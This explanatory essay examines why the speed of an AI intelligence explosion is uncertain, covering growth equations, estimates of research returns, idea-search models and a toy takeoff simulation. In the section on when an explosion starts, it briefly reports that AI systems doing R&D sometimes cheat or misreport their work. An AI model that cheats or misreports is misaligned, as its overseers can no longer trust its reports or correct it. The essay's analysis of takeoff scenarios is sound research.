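# Why the speed of an intelligence explosion is uncertain: design spaces, search failures and self-improving AI

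## What an intelligence explosion is and what its speed means

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research, so that advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. The process behind it is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, which then help build the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses this term more broadly, applying it even when humans still do almost all of the work or the gains soon taper off. In that broad sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun, but whether it will produce an explosion is an open question.

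### Good's argument

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from a short argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good, a statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and the resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, but declined to guess what principles they would use.

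As Ord points out, this passage only implies the repetition, in which the first machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and so on. Even if this chain never breaks, we can't yet conclude anything about its speed. Good's reasoning supports the claim that a better designer finds a next improvement, but an explosion requires the better designer to find it faster, or to find a larger one in the same time.

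Good's premises can hold at very different speeds, as an invented example shows. Each machine is twice as good as its predecessor on some agreed measure, and the first machine takes twelve months to design the second. If every later design takes half as long as the last, four new generations arrive in under two years. If every design takes twelve months, they take four years. If each design takes twice as long as the last, because the easy improvements were made first, they take fifteen years.

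*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), a paper by 22 researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, gives the usual explanation of why a better AI system would speed up the search for its successor. As AI systems become better and faster at research, they enlarge the research workforce, which then builds systems that enlarge it again. If a new method halves the computation that one automated researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. The paper weighs this growth against diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps such as long training runs that take time regardless of how many researchers there are.

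### One turn of the loop

AI research repeats four steps, whether people or machines do it. The researcher proposes a change, tests it, keeps or drops it, and uses the improved system.

A proposal is a choice from a design space, the set of all designs that a search could try, including every architecture (the plan of a neural network's parts and connections), every training method and every program. A hundred independent yes-or-no choices already give about 10^30 designs, far more than anyone could test. If every design has a score, the space can be pictured as a landscape with slopes, peaks and flat regions, where height is the score. On a slope, a searcher can make small changes and see which ones raise the score, but in a flat region small changes make no difference, so the searcher may do no better than picking designs at random.

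Testing uses most of the resources. Researchers usually care about the performance of a full-size system, and training one can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Researchers therefore rely on proxy tests, which stand in for the real result and take less time and compute. For example, they might train a small model for a few hours with the new method and the old, and assume that the better method will also be better at full size. If that assumption is wrong, they can accumulate changes that do nothing for the real system, or that harm it.

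The last step closes the loop only if the gain helps with further AI research. A model that has become better at translating poetry may be a better product without speeding up the next round of research. The discussion of *Recursion, Magic*, a 2008 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the term "reinvestable improvement" for gains that go into better tools for making still better tools.

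Loops of this kind can run through hardware or software. Software progress means getting more from a fixed stock of hardware through better algorithms, data, code and training methods. A better training method can be used in the next experiment, and a company can run an improved model on the machines it already owns. A better chip requires years of manufacturing and construction before it can be used. Ord calls the time for one trip around a loop its generation time and gives three examples. Designing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips, takes decades. Designing a better way to pretrain a model (the first and longest stage of its training) takes months. Redesigning a scaffold, the program that gives a model tools and instructions, can take seconds.

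The shortest loops may not matter most. Ord expects an agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold, but not the model inside it, to run out of improvements quickly, because the scaffold is a tiny part of what makes a system good at research. Software loops are faster than hardware loops, but the software loops that could improve a system most still take weeks or months.

### When it starts, how fast it goes and how far

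Arguments about intelligence explosions often fail to distinguish when one begins, how fast it proceeds and the level at which it stops. For example, *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online collection of objections with replies, includes an objection from the computer designer Jeff Hawkins. He says that a computer that can design faster computers might accelerate progress for a while, but that there are limits to how big and fast computers can be. The collection's reply is that physical limits leave room for enough intelligence to transform the solar system. Both points concern how far the process goes. Hawkins allows that progress might accelerate temporarily, and if that acceleration packed ten years of progress into one, it would be an intelligence explosion whatever happened afterwards. He also says that machines, like people, need training in particular domains and that training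 takes time, which does bear on speed.

Ord lists several limits that could take effect well before the ultimate physical ones. The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm. Silicon chips may fall short of what other hardware could do, and the available data may lack much of what a system would need to learn. The process may even stall early because of a weakness in the system that began it. Chan and colleagues agree that progress must eventually slow as it nears computational and physical limits, but are uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

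The start of an intelligence explosion depends on how much AI research AI systems can do without waiting for people. In late 2026, they write most of the code inside the companies that build them and complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that they carry out about a quarter of its research and development with only high-level human supervision. But they sometimes cheat, misreport their work or fail at tasks that experienced researchers can finish, so people still have to step in. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level an explosion requires but are probably approaching it.

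Progress accelerates when each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the one before, holds steady when doublings take equally long, and stalls when they take longer and longer. Under full automation, progress accelerates if a ratio called the returns to research effort, r, is above 1, holds steady if r equals 1, and stalls if r is below 1.

A process can be fast without continuing to accelerate. Ord considers the case in which automation makes everything happen ten times faster and changes nothing else. A decade of ordinary progress would then happen every year, but each doubling would still take as long as the last. The jump to the new pace would be dramatic enough for most purposes. Conversely, a process can accelerate too slowly to be called an explosion, as when doubling times shorten from ten years to nine and then to eight.

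Progress is also hard to measure. Chess programs have improved by roughly equal amounts per year on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Measured by strength, the same programs have improved exponentially. Ord concludes that one history of progress can look linear on one natural scale and exponential on another. Comparing dates avoids some of this problem. If a system arrives in 2028 that human researchers alone would have built in 2038, the ten years saved are the same on any scale, although nobody can observe when human researchers alone would have built it.

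Progress can also be fast without being sudden. In a smooth process, capability rises through many small gains, which may come quickly or slowly. In a jump, a single change produces a large gain. A jump can happen in a field that is otherwise moving slowly, and it may lead to nothing further. Long generation times can also make smooth progress look like a series of jumps. Ord compares the self-improvement loop to a microphone thirty metres from its loudspeaker, where the feedback grows louder in steps of about a tenth of a second. If each loop lasted months, outsiders would see capability rise in steps as new models came out, even if the underlying research advanced evenly.

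### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated these questions in a long series of blog posts, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in 2013. "Foom" imitates the sound of something taking off and refers to an AI system improving its own capabilities very quickly.

Yudkowsky expected a fast process that could happen within a single project. His main reason was that gains grow faster when they are reinvested. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he imagined a friend who buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the money. Over thirty years the friend collects $15,000. Had he reinvested every payment at the same rate, he would have gained about $33,000. Yudkowsky compared human researchers to this friend because they improve technology while their own brains stay much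 the same. An AI system that improves its own ability to do AI research is reinvesting its gains. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) concluded that such a loop should either peter out rapidly or "go FOOM". He thought a moderate pace, slow enough for people to follow but not so slow as to stop, was unlikely because it would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

His second reason is that intelligence may increase in jumps. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago and share 95% of their genetic material, yet he argued in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that the difference between their brains amounts to a discontinuity. Perhaps general intelligence has a threshold past which a modest further change makes a system far more powerful. In *Hard Takeoff* he called this only a light suggestion, which seems appropriate because it rests on a single case and evolution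 is a very different kind of search.

Hanson thought the change would be gradual, with many contributors, as it was when farming and industry spread. He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that improves a set of tools, uses the improved tools to improve them further, and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He then asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's. Engelbart proposed using computers this way in 1962, and his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. He had the right idea years before nearly everyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed.

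Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. He made the same point about minds in a passage that *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes. He compared minds to cities, which have many parts that depend on one another, and said nobody ever knows enough to redesign the whole at once. He added that competitors copy what works, so the more information leaks between them, the smaller the lead any one of them can hold.

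Hanson's doubts were mainly about a *local* explosion. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints his later description of the scenario, in which one AI system and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a world scale, find a big innovation in software architecture, and pull ahead of everyone else. Whether progress is local is a separate question from whether it is fast. Several companies could accelerate together by copying one another. Hanson's argument about leaks would then be a reason to doubt that any one of them could keep a lasting lead, but it wouldn't show that the whole field must move slowly. The companies of 2026 do not fit either man's picture well. They employ thousands of researchers between them rather than a small team, but they use their newest systems internally first, much as UberTool would have done.

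The argument from small insights is harder to dismiss. If better designs come from thousands of minor gains, somebody has to find and test each one. One reply in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* is that an AI system could do this itself, since software can work quickly, copy itself and improve in thousands of ways at once. Engelbart's tools helped people with their work but did not add researchers, so his failure is weak evidence against a process that adds them. But Hanson's community included users as well as builders, and extra copies of a researcher do not supply the experience of using a tool in the outside world. The 2008 debate could not settle how much that matters for AI research, where many experiments can run entirely inside a data centre.

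Yudkowsky's claim that the pace would be either negligible or explosive lacks an estimate of the growth rate. As a reader who commented on *Hard Takeoff* objected, compound growth can have any rate, so the equation alone does not separate fast from slow. Ord gives a further reason to expect a steady phase, which is that generation times probably cannot shrink forever. Once they reach a floor, a loop that improves the system by a fixed proportion each time produces steady exponential growth, even without finely balanced diminishing returns. In the sequence Ord finds plausible, progress starts at the pace of human research, accelerates as automation shortens the loop, continues at a constant and much higher rate, and levels off as improvements run out.

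## The growth equation that separates acceleration from stalling

Once AI systems do all of the research, every improvement has two effects on the search for the next one. It adds research labour, and it uses up one of the easier ideas. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation that weighs growing research labour against ideas that become harder to find. He wrote it for the technology of a whole economy, and several recent models of an intelligence explosion borrow it. Chan and colleagues use this form:

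dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

### The terms

A is software quality. If today's software has A = 1, software that gets the same results from half the computation has A = 2. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. E is effective research labour, the combined research work of people and AI systems, measured in human researchers.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra progress comes from adding researchers who work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast, because the researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes". Ord explains that λ is at most 1 in the standard version of the model.

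The exponent β (beta) is easier to interpret after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed into a percentage growth rate:

(1/A) · dA/dt = A^(−β) · E^λ

A positive β means that improvements become harder to find as the software gets better. If β is 1, for example, doubling A halves the annual percentage growth that a workforce of fixed size can produce. That growth rate stays constant if β is 0.

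The two exponents determine how many researchers a field must add to keep growing at the same rate. When A doubles, the factor A^(−β) shrinks, and E must rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ) to compensate. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort, so each doubling of A requires 1/r doublings of research labour. For the US economy as a whole, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cites an earlier estimate of 0.32 for r and gives its own estimate of 0.25. At those values, keeping productivity growth steady takes roughly nine to sixteen times as much research effort each time productivity doubles.

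### Full automation

When people do the research, E grows mainly through hiring. Under full automation, AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips do the research, so E grows whenever the software improves. The simplest assumption is that E = kA for some constant k.

Whether that assumption holds depends on what A measures. If A is inference efficiency, meaning how little computation a finished system needs to do its work, the assumption holds exactly, because doubling A doubles the automated workforce. If A is training efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to train a system to a given level, doubling A gives developers a more capable system for the same training compute. E is then proportional to A only if the added capability is worth exactly as much as doubling the number of researchers, which Chan and colleagues concede may not be true.

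Putting kA in place of E gives

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · (kA)^λ = c · A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

and dividing by A again gives the growth rate:

(1/A) · dA/dt = c · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls and progress stalls. For positive β, λ > β is equivalent to r > 1. This condition also fits the count of researchers above. Each doubling of A now supplies one doubling of labour, and keeping the pace requires 1/r doublings, so the labour supplied exceeds the labour needed whenever r is above 1.

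Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, make the same point with a simple example. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half. If it takes six, they need three months. The break-even point is four papers, twice as many as the first doubling took. Ideas are getting harder to find in all these cases, so we can't tell from that alone whether progress will stall.

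### One example in three versions

Suppose that A doubles in the first 4.5 months after full automation. Chan and colleagues use this figure because it is a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements alone double training efficiency. Each later doubling takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before. Nine doublings make the software 512 times better, and the time they take depends heavily on λ − β:

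| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 76% as long | about 0.5 months | about 17 months |
| 0 | equally long | 4.5 months | 40.5 months |
| −0.3 | 1.23 times as long | about 24 months | about 107 months |

Chan and colleagues use the value 0.39. They averaged estimates for three areas of AI research and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With this value, progress after 17 months is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The other two values are invented for comparison.

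The three versions would be hard to tell apart in the early months of full automation. After six months, A is about 2.6 in the accelerating version, 2.5 in the steady one and 2.4 in the stalling one, and this spread is much smaller than the uncertainty in any current measurement of software progress. After a year, A is about 13, 6 and 5 respectively.

The starting pace also matters, because every total in the table scales with the length of the first doubling. Eth and Davidson suppose that the arrival of a huge automated workforce would by itself cut the doubling time to about a month. The nine doublings would then take about 4 months if progress accelerates, 9 if it stays steady and 24 if it stalls. Even the stalling case finishes sooner than steady progress at today's pace would. The 17-month calculation does not include this initial jump.

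The value of r also doesn't determine by itself how strongly progress accelerates. Exponents of 1.4 and 1.0 give the same r as exponents of 0.7 and 0.5, but the nine doublings take about 17 months with the larger pair and about 25 with the smaller.

### Where the equation must fail

In the accelerating version the doublings take 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months, 2.0 months and so on. Because each is a fixed fraction of the last, infinitely many of them fit into a finite time:

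4.5 / (1 − 0.763) ≈ 19 months

By month 19, A has passed every finite level. The equation gives a date like this for any r above 1. Real progress can't do this, because some problems have to be solved in order and hardware speed is limited. The equation may fail within the first year, because the third doubling takes less than the three months that a full-size training run can take. To keep pace with the equation, developers would need much shorter training runs or improvements that don't require a new run.

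AI progress could still be fast at first, even though it can't reach the infinity the equation predicts. Ord compares this infinity to those in physics, from which physicists infer that some effect missing from the model must take over before that point. Exponential growth describes many populations well until they run short of food, and the accelerating curve could likewise fit AI progress over a wide range of capabilities before something stops it.

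Ord also shows that accelerating growth need not reach infinity in a finite time. In the equation dA/dt = A · log(A), each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage. A eventually overtakes every exponential, but its doubling times don't shrink fast enough for infinitely many doublings to fit into a finite time. Jones's equation cannot produce this kind of growth because it uses fixed powers of A, so part of the apparent choice between a stall and a runaway comes from the form of the equation.

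### Estimates from the past

Nobody has yet observed research under full automation, so every estimate of r comes from a period when people did the work. If software quality and research labour have both grown at steady rates, the equation reduces to a simple ratio:

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of E

If software quality doubles every 12 months while the workforce doubles every 18 months, r is 1.5.

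Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research labour using publication counts from OpenAlex, a database of academic papers. They describe this measure as the number of papers in each field, while Chan and colleagues describe it as the number of different authors. They had only an average growth rate for software quality in each field, so they could not fit a curve. Instead, they used Bayesian inference, starting from a broad range of possible parameter values and narrowing it with the little data available.

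The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% credible interval for language models, the range that contains r with 90% probability if the model behind the estimate is right, runs from 1.069 to 3.212. The interval is 0.727 to 2.094 for computer vision and 0.380 to 2.708 for reinforcement learning, so both include values below 1. If these estimates are taken at face value, acceleration is more likely than a stall in all three fields, but a stall is a serious possibility in computer vision and reinforcement learning.

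Averaging gives an r of about 1.39, but the exponents behind that average look wrong when taken separately. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, the opposite of stepping on toes. Ho and Whitfill call a λ above 1 unrealistic. They say the data cannot determine λ and β individually, and hope that their ratio, r, is more reliable. If we lower λ to 1 and keep the ratio, the nine doublings take about 21 months instead of 17. If we keep β at 1.01 instead, r drops to 0.99 and the acceleration disappears.

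The best data come from computer chess, a field further from modern AI. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test every proposed change and record how much it improves the program's play. Epoch AI used the number of tests as the research input and converted the gains in playing strength into equivalent gains in computing time. This produced an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is slightly below the threshold but doesn't exclude values above it. Epoch AI gave this estimate more weight than its estimates for other kinds of software, where it had only a single average growth rate and couldn't check whether the equation fitted. Eth and Davidson give it less weight, because the chess programs in the study did not use deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Both judgements seem reasonable, since the chess data are better but less relevant to modern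 AI.

Eth and Davidson define r slightly differently, as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research ever done in the field. This matches λ/β when λ is 1. They start from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, which is 1.4 with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. They argue that the true value could be up to twice as high, because the data leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds. They allow for perhaps another doubling because efficiency figures don't count abilities that earlier systems lacked altogether. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power and an explosion driven by software alone would not.

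They put the probability of such an explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stays fixed once AI research is fully automated and that people don't intervene. The adjustments behind this range rest mostly on judgement. The argument for doubling r to account for later improvements, for example, draws on Anthropic's informal estimate that these contribute about as much each year as better training algorithms do. The rough agreement with Ho and Whitfill isn't independent confirmation, since both estimates use Epoch AI's method and similar data.

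### Which way the errors push

A modest error would reverse the conclusion. The true value of r would be 1 if it were 28% lower than the estimate of 1.39, and several of the known problems could cause an error at least that large.

Publication counts can make the estimate of r too high or too low if they grow at a different rate from the research effort that improved the software. For example, the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, uses a technique that computer vision researchers had developed, and a count of language papers leaves out their work. If the number of uncounted researchers grew more slowly than the number counted, total effort grew more slowly than the count suggests, and the true r is higher than the estimate. The reverse is true if their number grew faster. Ho and Whitfill lean towards a higher r than estimates based on AI companies alone give, because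 academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies. The estimate will also be too low if a booming field attracts many beginners, because its headcount then grows faster than its research capacity.

The estimates for vision and language measure training efficiency, but the size of an automated workforce depends most directly on inference efficiency. Suppose that each doubling of training efficiency produces only a fraction of a doubling in research labour. With the averaged exponents above, progress accelerates only if that fraction is more than about 0.72.

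Some improvements in training efficiency would increase the workforce less than proportionally. Eth and Davidson point out that developers usually do best to increase a model's size and its training data together. If a new method gets the same performance from a model half the size, developers also need only half the data, so training takes a quarter of the compute while running the model takes half. Training efficiency has then doubled twice and the workforce once, a fraction of 0.5. Other techniques reduce the compute needed to run a model but not to train it. In image recognition, the one case where Eth and Davidson could compare the two directly, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and inference efficiency every 15.

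Greater capability could instead make the true r higher than the estimates. Chan and colleagues note that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. If so, using a gain in training efficiency to build a smarter system could be worth far more than doubling the workforce. Nobody has measured how much research labour a given gain in capability is worth, so this could be the largest error in the estimates.

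The estimates are too high because they leave out the growth of computing power. Some of the progress they attribute to researchers' labour probably came from larger experiments, or from methods that help only at large scale. Ho and Whitfill also calculated r with computing power counted as a research input, using OpenAI's spending and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. The company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in language models roughly tripled. With compute weighted at two-thirds, its approximate share of research spending, these figures give an r of about 0.96. This assumes that labour and compute grow together. If only labour can grow, a standard economic model multiplies r by one-third, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1.

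That correction is far larger than the 28% needed to reverse the result, but it holds only if labour can replace compute as much as the model assumes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far it can at four AI companies and got opposite answers from two versions of their model.

Even a perfect estimate of r would describe only the past. Jones's equation has worked for inputs and outputs that grow by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply the workforce many times within a few years. Eth and Davidson add that earlier researchers could find easy improvements each time hardware reached a new scale. With hardware fixed, researchers would lose this source of improvements, so r could fall soon after automation, well before physical limits force it down. They infer that an explosion is more likely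 if full automation comes early, while r is still high.

How long r could stay above 1 depends on how much room for improvement is left. Eth and Davidson make a rough comparison with the human brain, which may perform about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood. Training the largest AI systems took close to 10^26 when they wrote. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a hundredfold improvement, or between six and seven doublings. The improvement would be greater for the larger systems they expect by the time of full automation. The brain figure is very uncertain, and the comparison leaves out the structure that evolution gives a brain before any learning begins, but nothing suggests that the brain is the most efficient learner possible. In the accelerating version of the example, six doublings take about 15 months, and progress is then five times as fast as at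 the start.

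## How the supply of good ideas sets the returns to research

Estimates of r measure past returns to research but don't explain them. One explanation treats every research attempt as a draw from a fixed pool of possible ideas, most of them poor and a few very good. The returns to research then depend on how rare the very good ideas are.

### Research as repeated draws

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, used this idea to explain why the number of industrial researchers had risen sharply over forty years while inventors kept patenting at roughly the same rate and productivity kept growing steadily. In his model, researchers draw new production techniques at random. A technique matters only if it beats the best one found so far, so breakthroughs become rarer as the best technique improves.

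New records become rarer at the same rate whatever the pool. After K draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1 in K, because it is as likely as any earlier draw to be the best so far. The first 1,000 draws produce about 7.5 records on average, and the next 999,000 produce only about 7 more.

The size of the records does depend on the pool, particularly on its tail, which is how quickly the chance of a very good draw falls as the bar rises. The table uses the level that one draw in K exceeds as the typical best of K draws.

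| Distribution of idea quality | Typical best of 1,000 draws | Typical best of 1,000,000 draws | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1.001 |
| Standard normal | 3.1 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 2 |
| Lognormal (the logarithm is standard normal) | 22 | 116 | 5.3 |
| Pareto with index 2 | 32 | 1,000 | 32 |

A thousand times as much research barely improves the result in the uniform case, where quality has an upper limit. It doubles the result under an exponential tail and multiplies it by 32 under the Pareto tail. In a Pareto distribution with index α, the chance that a draw exceeds x is x^(−α). With an index of 2, an idea twice as good is four times as rare, however good the ideas already are. Under the exponential tail, doubling quality from 6.9 to 13.8 makes an idea a thousand times as rare, and doubling it again to 27.6 makes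 it a million times rarer still.

The model assumes that the draws are independent, so researchers learn nothing from one draw about where to look next. In real searches, one step often depends on the last.

### From the tail to r

The Pareto case leads directly to the growth equation. Let A be the quality of the best idea so far, and suppose that it follows its typical value, A = K^(1/α). If each researcher makes one draw per unit of time, K grows at rate E, the amount of research labour. Differentiating gives

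dA/dt = (1/α) · K^(1/α − 1) · E

and since K = A^α,

dA/dt = (1/α) · A^(1−α) · E

Apart from the constant 1/α, this is Jones's equation with β = α and λ = 1. The returns to research effort are therefore r = λ/β = 1/α.

If research is fully automated and E is proportional to A, the percentage growth rate of A rises only when α is below 1. When α is exactly 1, A grows by a constant percentage. When α is 2, A rises by the same absolute amount each month, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

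A Pareto distribution with an index α below 1 has a tail so heavy that the distribution has no finite average. When a draw beats the current best, the chance that it is at least twice as good is 2^(−α). The averaged estimate of r for AI research, about 1.39, corresponds to an index of 0.72, so about 61% of breakthroughs would at least double the quality of what they replace. That is hard to reconcile with Hanson's view that progress comes mostly from many small insights.

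The mismatch is smaller if software has many parts and researchers improve each one separately, much as Kortum's researchers work on many different goods. If the quality of the whole is the geometric mean of 100 parts, doubling the quality of one part improves the whole by only 0.7%. Much of r's value may also come from discoveries that make later ones easier. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), an earlier version of Kortum's work, leaves out such spillovers for simplicity. It suggests adding them by letting each success shift the distribution of undiscovered techniques, in which case r would no longer equal 1/α.

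If the tail is exponential, A grows only as ln K, which means K = e^A and

dA/dt = e^(−A) · E

With a fixed workforce, progress is logarithmic, so each further gain of 2.3 units multiplies the total research required by about ten. Automation hardly helps, because difficulty grows as e^A while the workforce grows only in proportion to A. The value of r also falls as research accumulates. Measured as Eth and Davidson do, by the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, r is about 0.14 after a thousand draws and 0.07 after a million.

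Whether a tail counts as heavy also depends on the scale used to measure quality. If the logarithm of quality has an exponential tail, quality itself has a Pareto tail. For example, Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so if chess programs' Elo ratings followed an exponential distribution, their playing strengths would follow a Pareto distribution. For an intelligence explosion, the relevant scale is the one on which doubling A doubles the research workforce.

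### Recombining old ideas

The discussion so far has assumed that researchers draw ideas from the pool one at a time. But many new ideas are combinations of old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows far faster than the number of ideas. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared this to an agricultural research station that breeds new plant varieties by crossing existing ones. He concluded that, with so many possible combinations, growth is limited mainly by people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones.

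Charles Jones, the economist behind the growth equation, later combined Weitzman's idea with Kortum's in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022). In his model, every idea is a recipe that either includes or leaves out each known ingredient, so N ingredients make 2^N recipes. Ten ingredients make about a thousand recipes and twenty make about a million, so moving from the first column of results to the second in the table above takes only twice as many ingredients.

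Because N ingredients can be combined into 2^N recipes, steady growth is possible with a thin tail and doesn't require a Pareto tail. Under an exponential tail, the quality of the best of 2^N recipes is proportional to ln(2^N), and so to N. If the number of ingredients that researchers have worked through grows by 3% a year, the quality of the best recipe also grows by about 3% a year in the long run. Under a normal distribution, quality grows with the square root of N, so the long-run rate is about 1.5% a year.

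Jones found that steady exponential growth still requires a tail whose thickness falls within a certain range. A lognormal distribution, whose tail is somewhat heavier, gives a growth rate that keeps rising. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model lifespans, has such a thin tail that even 2^N draws produce only linear progress.

Jones assumed that the number of researchers grows with the population, but we can calculate r for his model by replacing them with an automated workforce. If each researcher works through a fixed number of new ingredients a year, then under an exponential tail A is proportional to N, so dA/dt is proportional to E and r is 1. Under a normal distribution, r is 0.5. Recombination makes progress faster than logarithmic, but in these two cases it isn't enough to make progress accelerate. Acceleration also requires earlier ingredients to make later ones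 easier to work through. If the rate at which researchers add ingredients rises with the square root of N, r doubles to 2 under the exponential tail and to 1 under the normal distribution.

All of this depends on researchers finding the best of 2^N recipes, and they can't test them all. Adding one ingredient to a stock of a hundred creates about 10^30 new recipes. Jones replies that most combinations are obviously bad and take no time to reject. The economist George Akerlof is said to have called them "chicken ice cream". Similarly, chess grandmasters often find the best move without examining most lines of play. In the simplest version of Jones's model, the number of recipes that beat the current best grows only in proportion to the number of researchers, so each researcher would need to study a constant number of them closely.

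That reply works only if researchers can recognise bad recipes without testing them. If every recipe needed its own training run, K would grow with the number of runs instead of with 2^N, and under a thin tail progress would be logarithmic again. Jones's assumption that draws are independent makes this harder to judge. Two recipes that share 99 of their 100 ingredients probably have similar quality, so testing both adds less than two independent draws would. But that similarity also lets a researcher predict that a recipe will fail. Jones left correlated draws for future work, though he expected his result to hold if the correlation fades quickly as recipes become less similar.

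Patent counts are one way to test the two models. With Kortum's Pareto tail, each new idea is a proportional improvement, so a constant flow of ideas sustains steady growth. With Jones's thin tail, the typical new idea is only slightly better than the last, so steady growth requires an ever-larger flow of ideas. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model, but by 2019 the number had risen to 186,000, or 390,000 with foreign inventors included.

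Changes in patent law could explain part of this rise, so Jones also looked at breakthrough patents, which other researchers had identified from the patents' text as new and influential. The number of these per year rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, but was roughly flat from 1950 to 1980. Jones concluded that the evidence favours his model, but acknowledged that no measure of innovation is very good.

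Drug research shows recombination more directly, because chemists can list the building blocks of a molecule. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, examined patented anti-allergic drugs from 1990 to 2010 and found that 79% recombined known building blocks, while 13% introduced a new one. New building blocks also became less common over time. In his model of the industry, removing recombination cuts growth by 80% at first and eventually reduces it to zero. However, the drugs in his data had already passed screening, in which companies may test millions of molecules to find a few worth patenting, so a large supply of combinations doesn't remove the need for testing.

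### A searcher that improves its own search

In the automated version of the draws model, better software adds researchers. It could also make each researcher search more widely. *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, simulates this second effect with an optimiser that searches a space of optimisers.

The space is a grid in which every point is an algorithm with a score for its intelligence. niplav filled the grid with a method for generating artificial mountain ranges, so neighbouring points have similar scores. The optimiser starts at a random point and repeats the same steps:

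1. Its resources grow by 0.1%, and its effective intelligence is its score multiplied by those resources.
2. It moves to the best adjacent point, if that point is better than its own.
3. It examines every point in a block around itself and moves to the best one. In the code, the number of points in the block grows roughly with the square of the optimiser's effective intelligence.

Once the optimiser has reached the highest point in its block, it becomes more intelligent only as its resources grow. The block slowly expands until it includes a higher peak. The optimiser then moves there, and its greater intelligence lets it search a much larger block in the next step, where it may find an even higher peak. In one run, a single jump made the system about 16 times as intelligent.

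niplav ran the model once in each of 14 spaces, for 2,048 steps each time. Nine runs had at least one jump after the first step:

| Dimensions | Spaces tried | Jumps in each run, from the smallest space to the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 |

niplav suggested that jumps are more numerous, larger and later in bigger spaces and in spaces with more dimensions. The evidence for an effect of dimension is weak. The eight-dimensional run had two medium-sized jumps, both early, and niplav thought the three-dimensional run with two jumps was probably invalid because of an error in the size of its grid.

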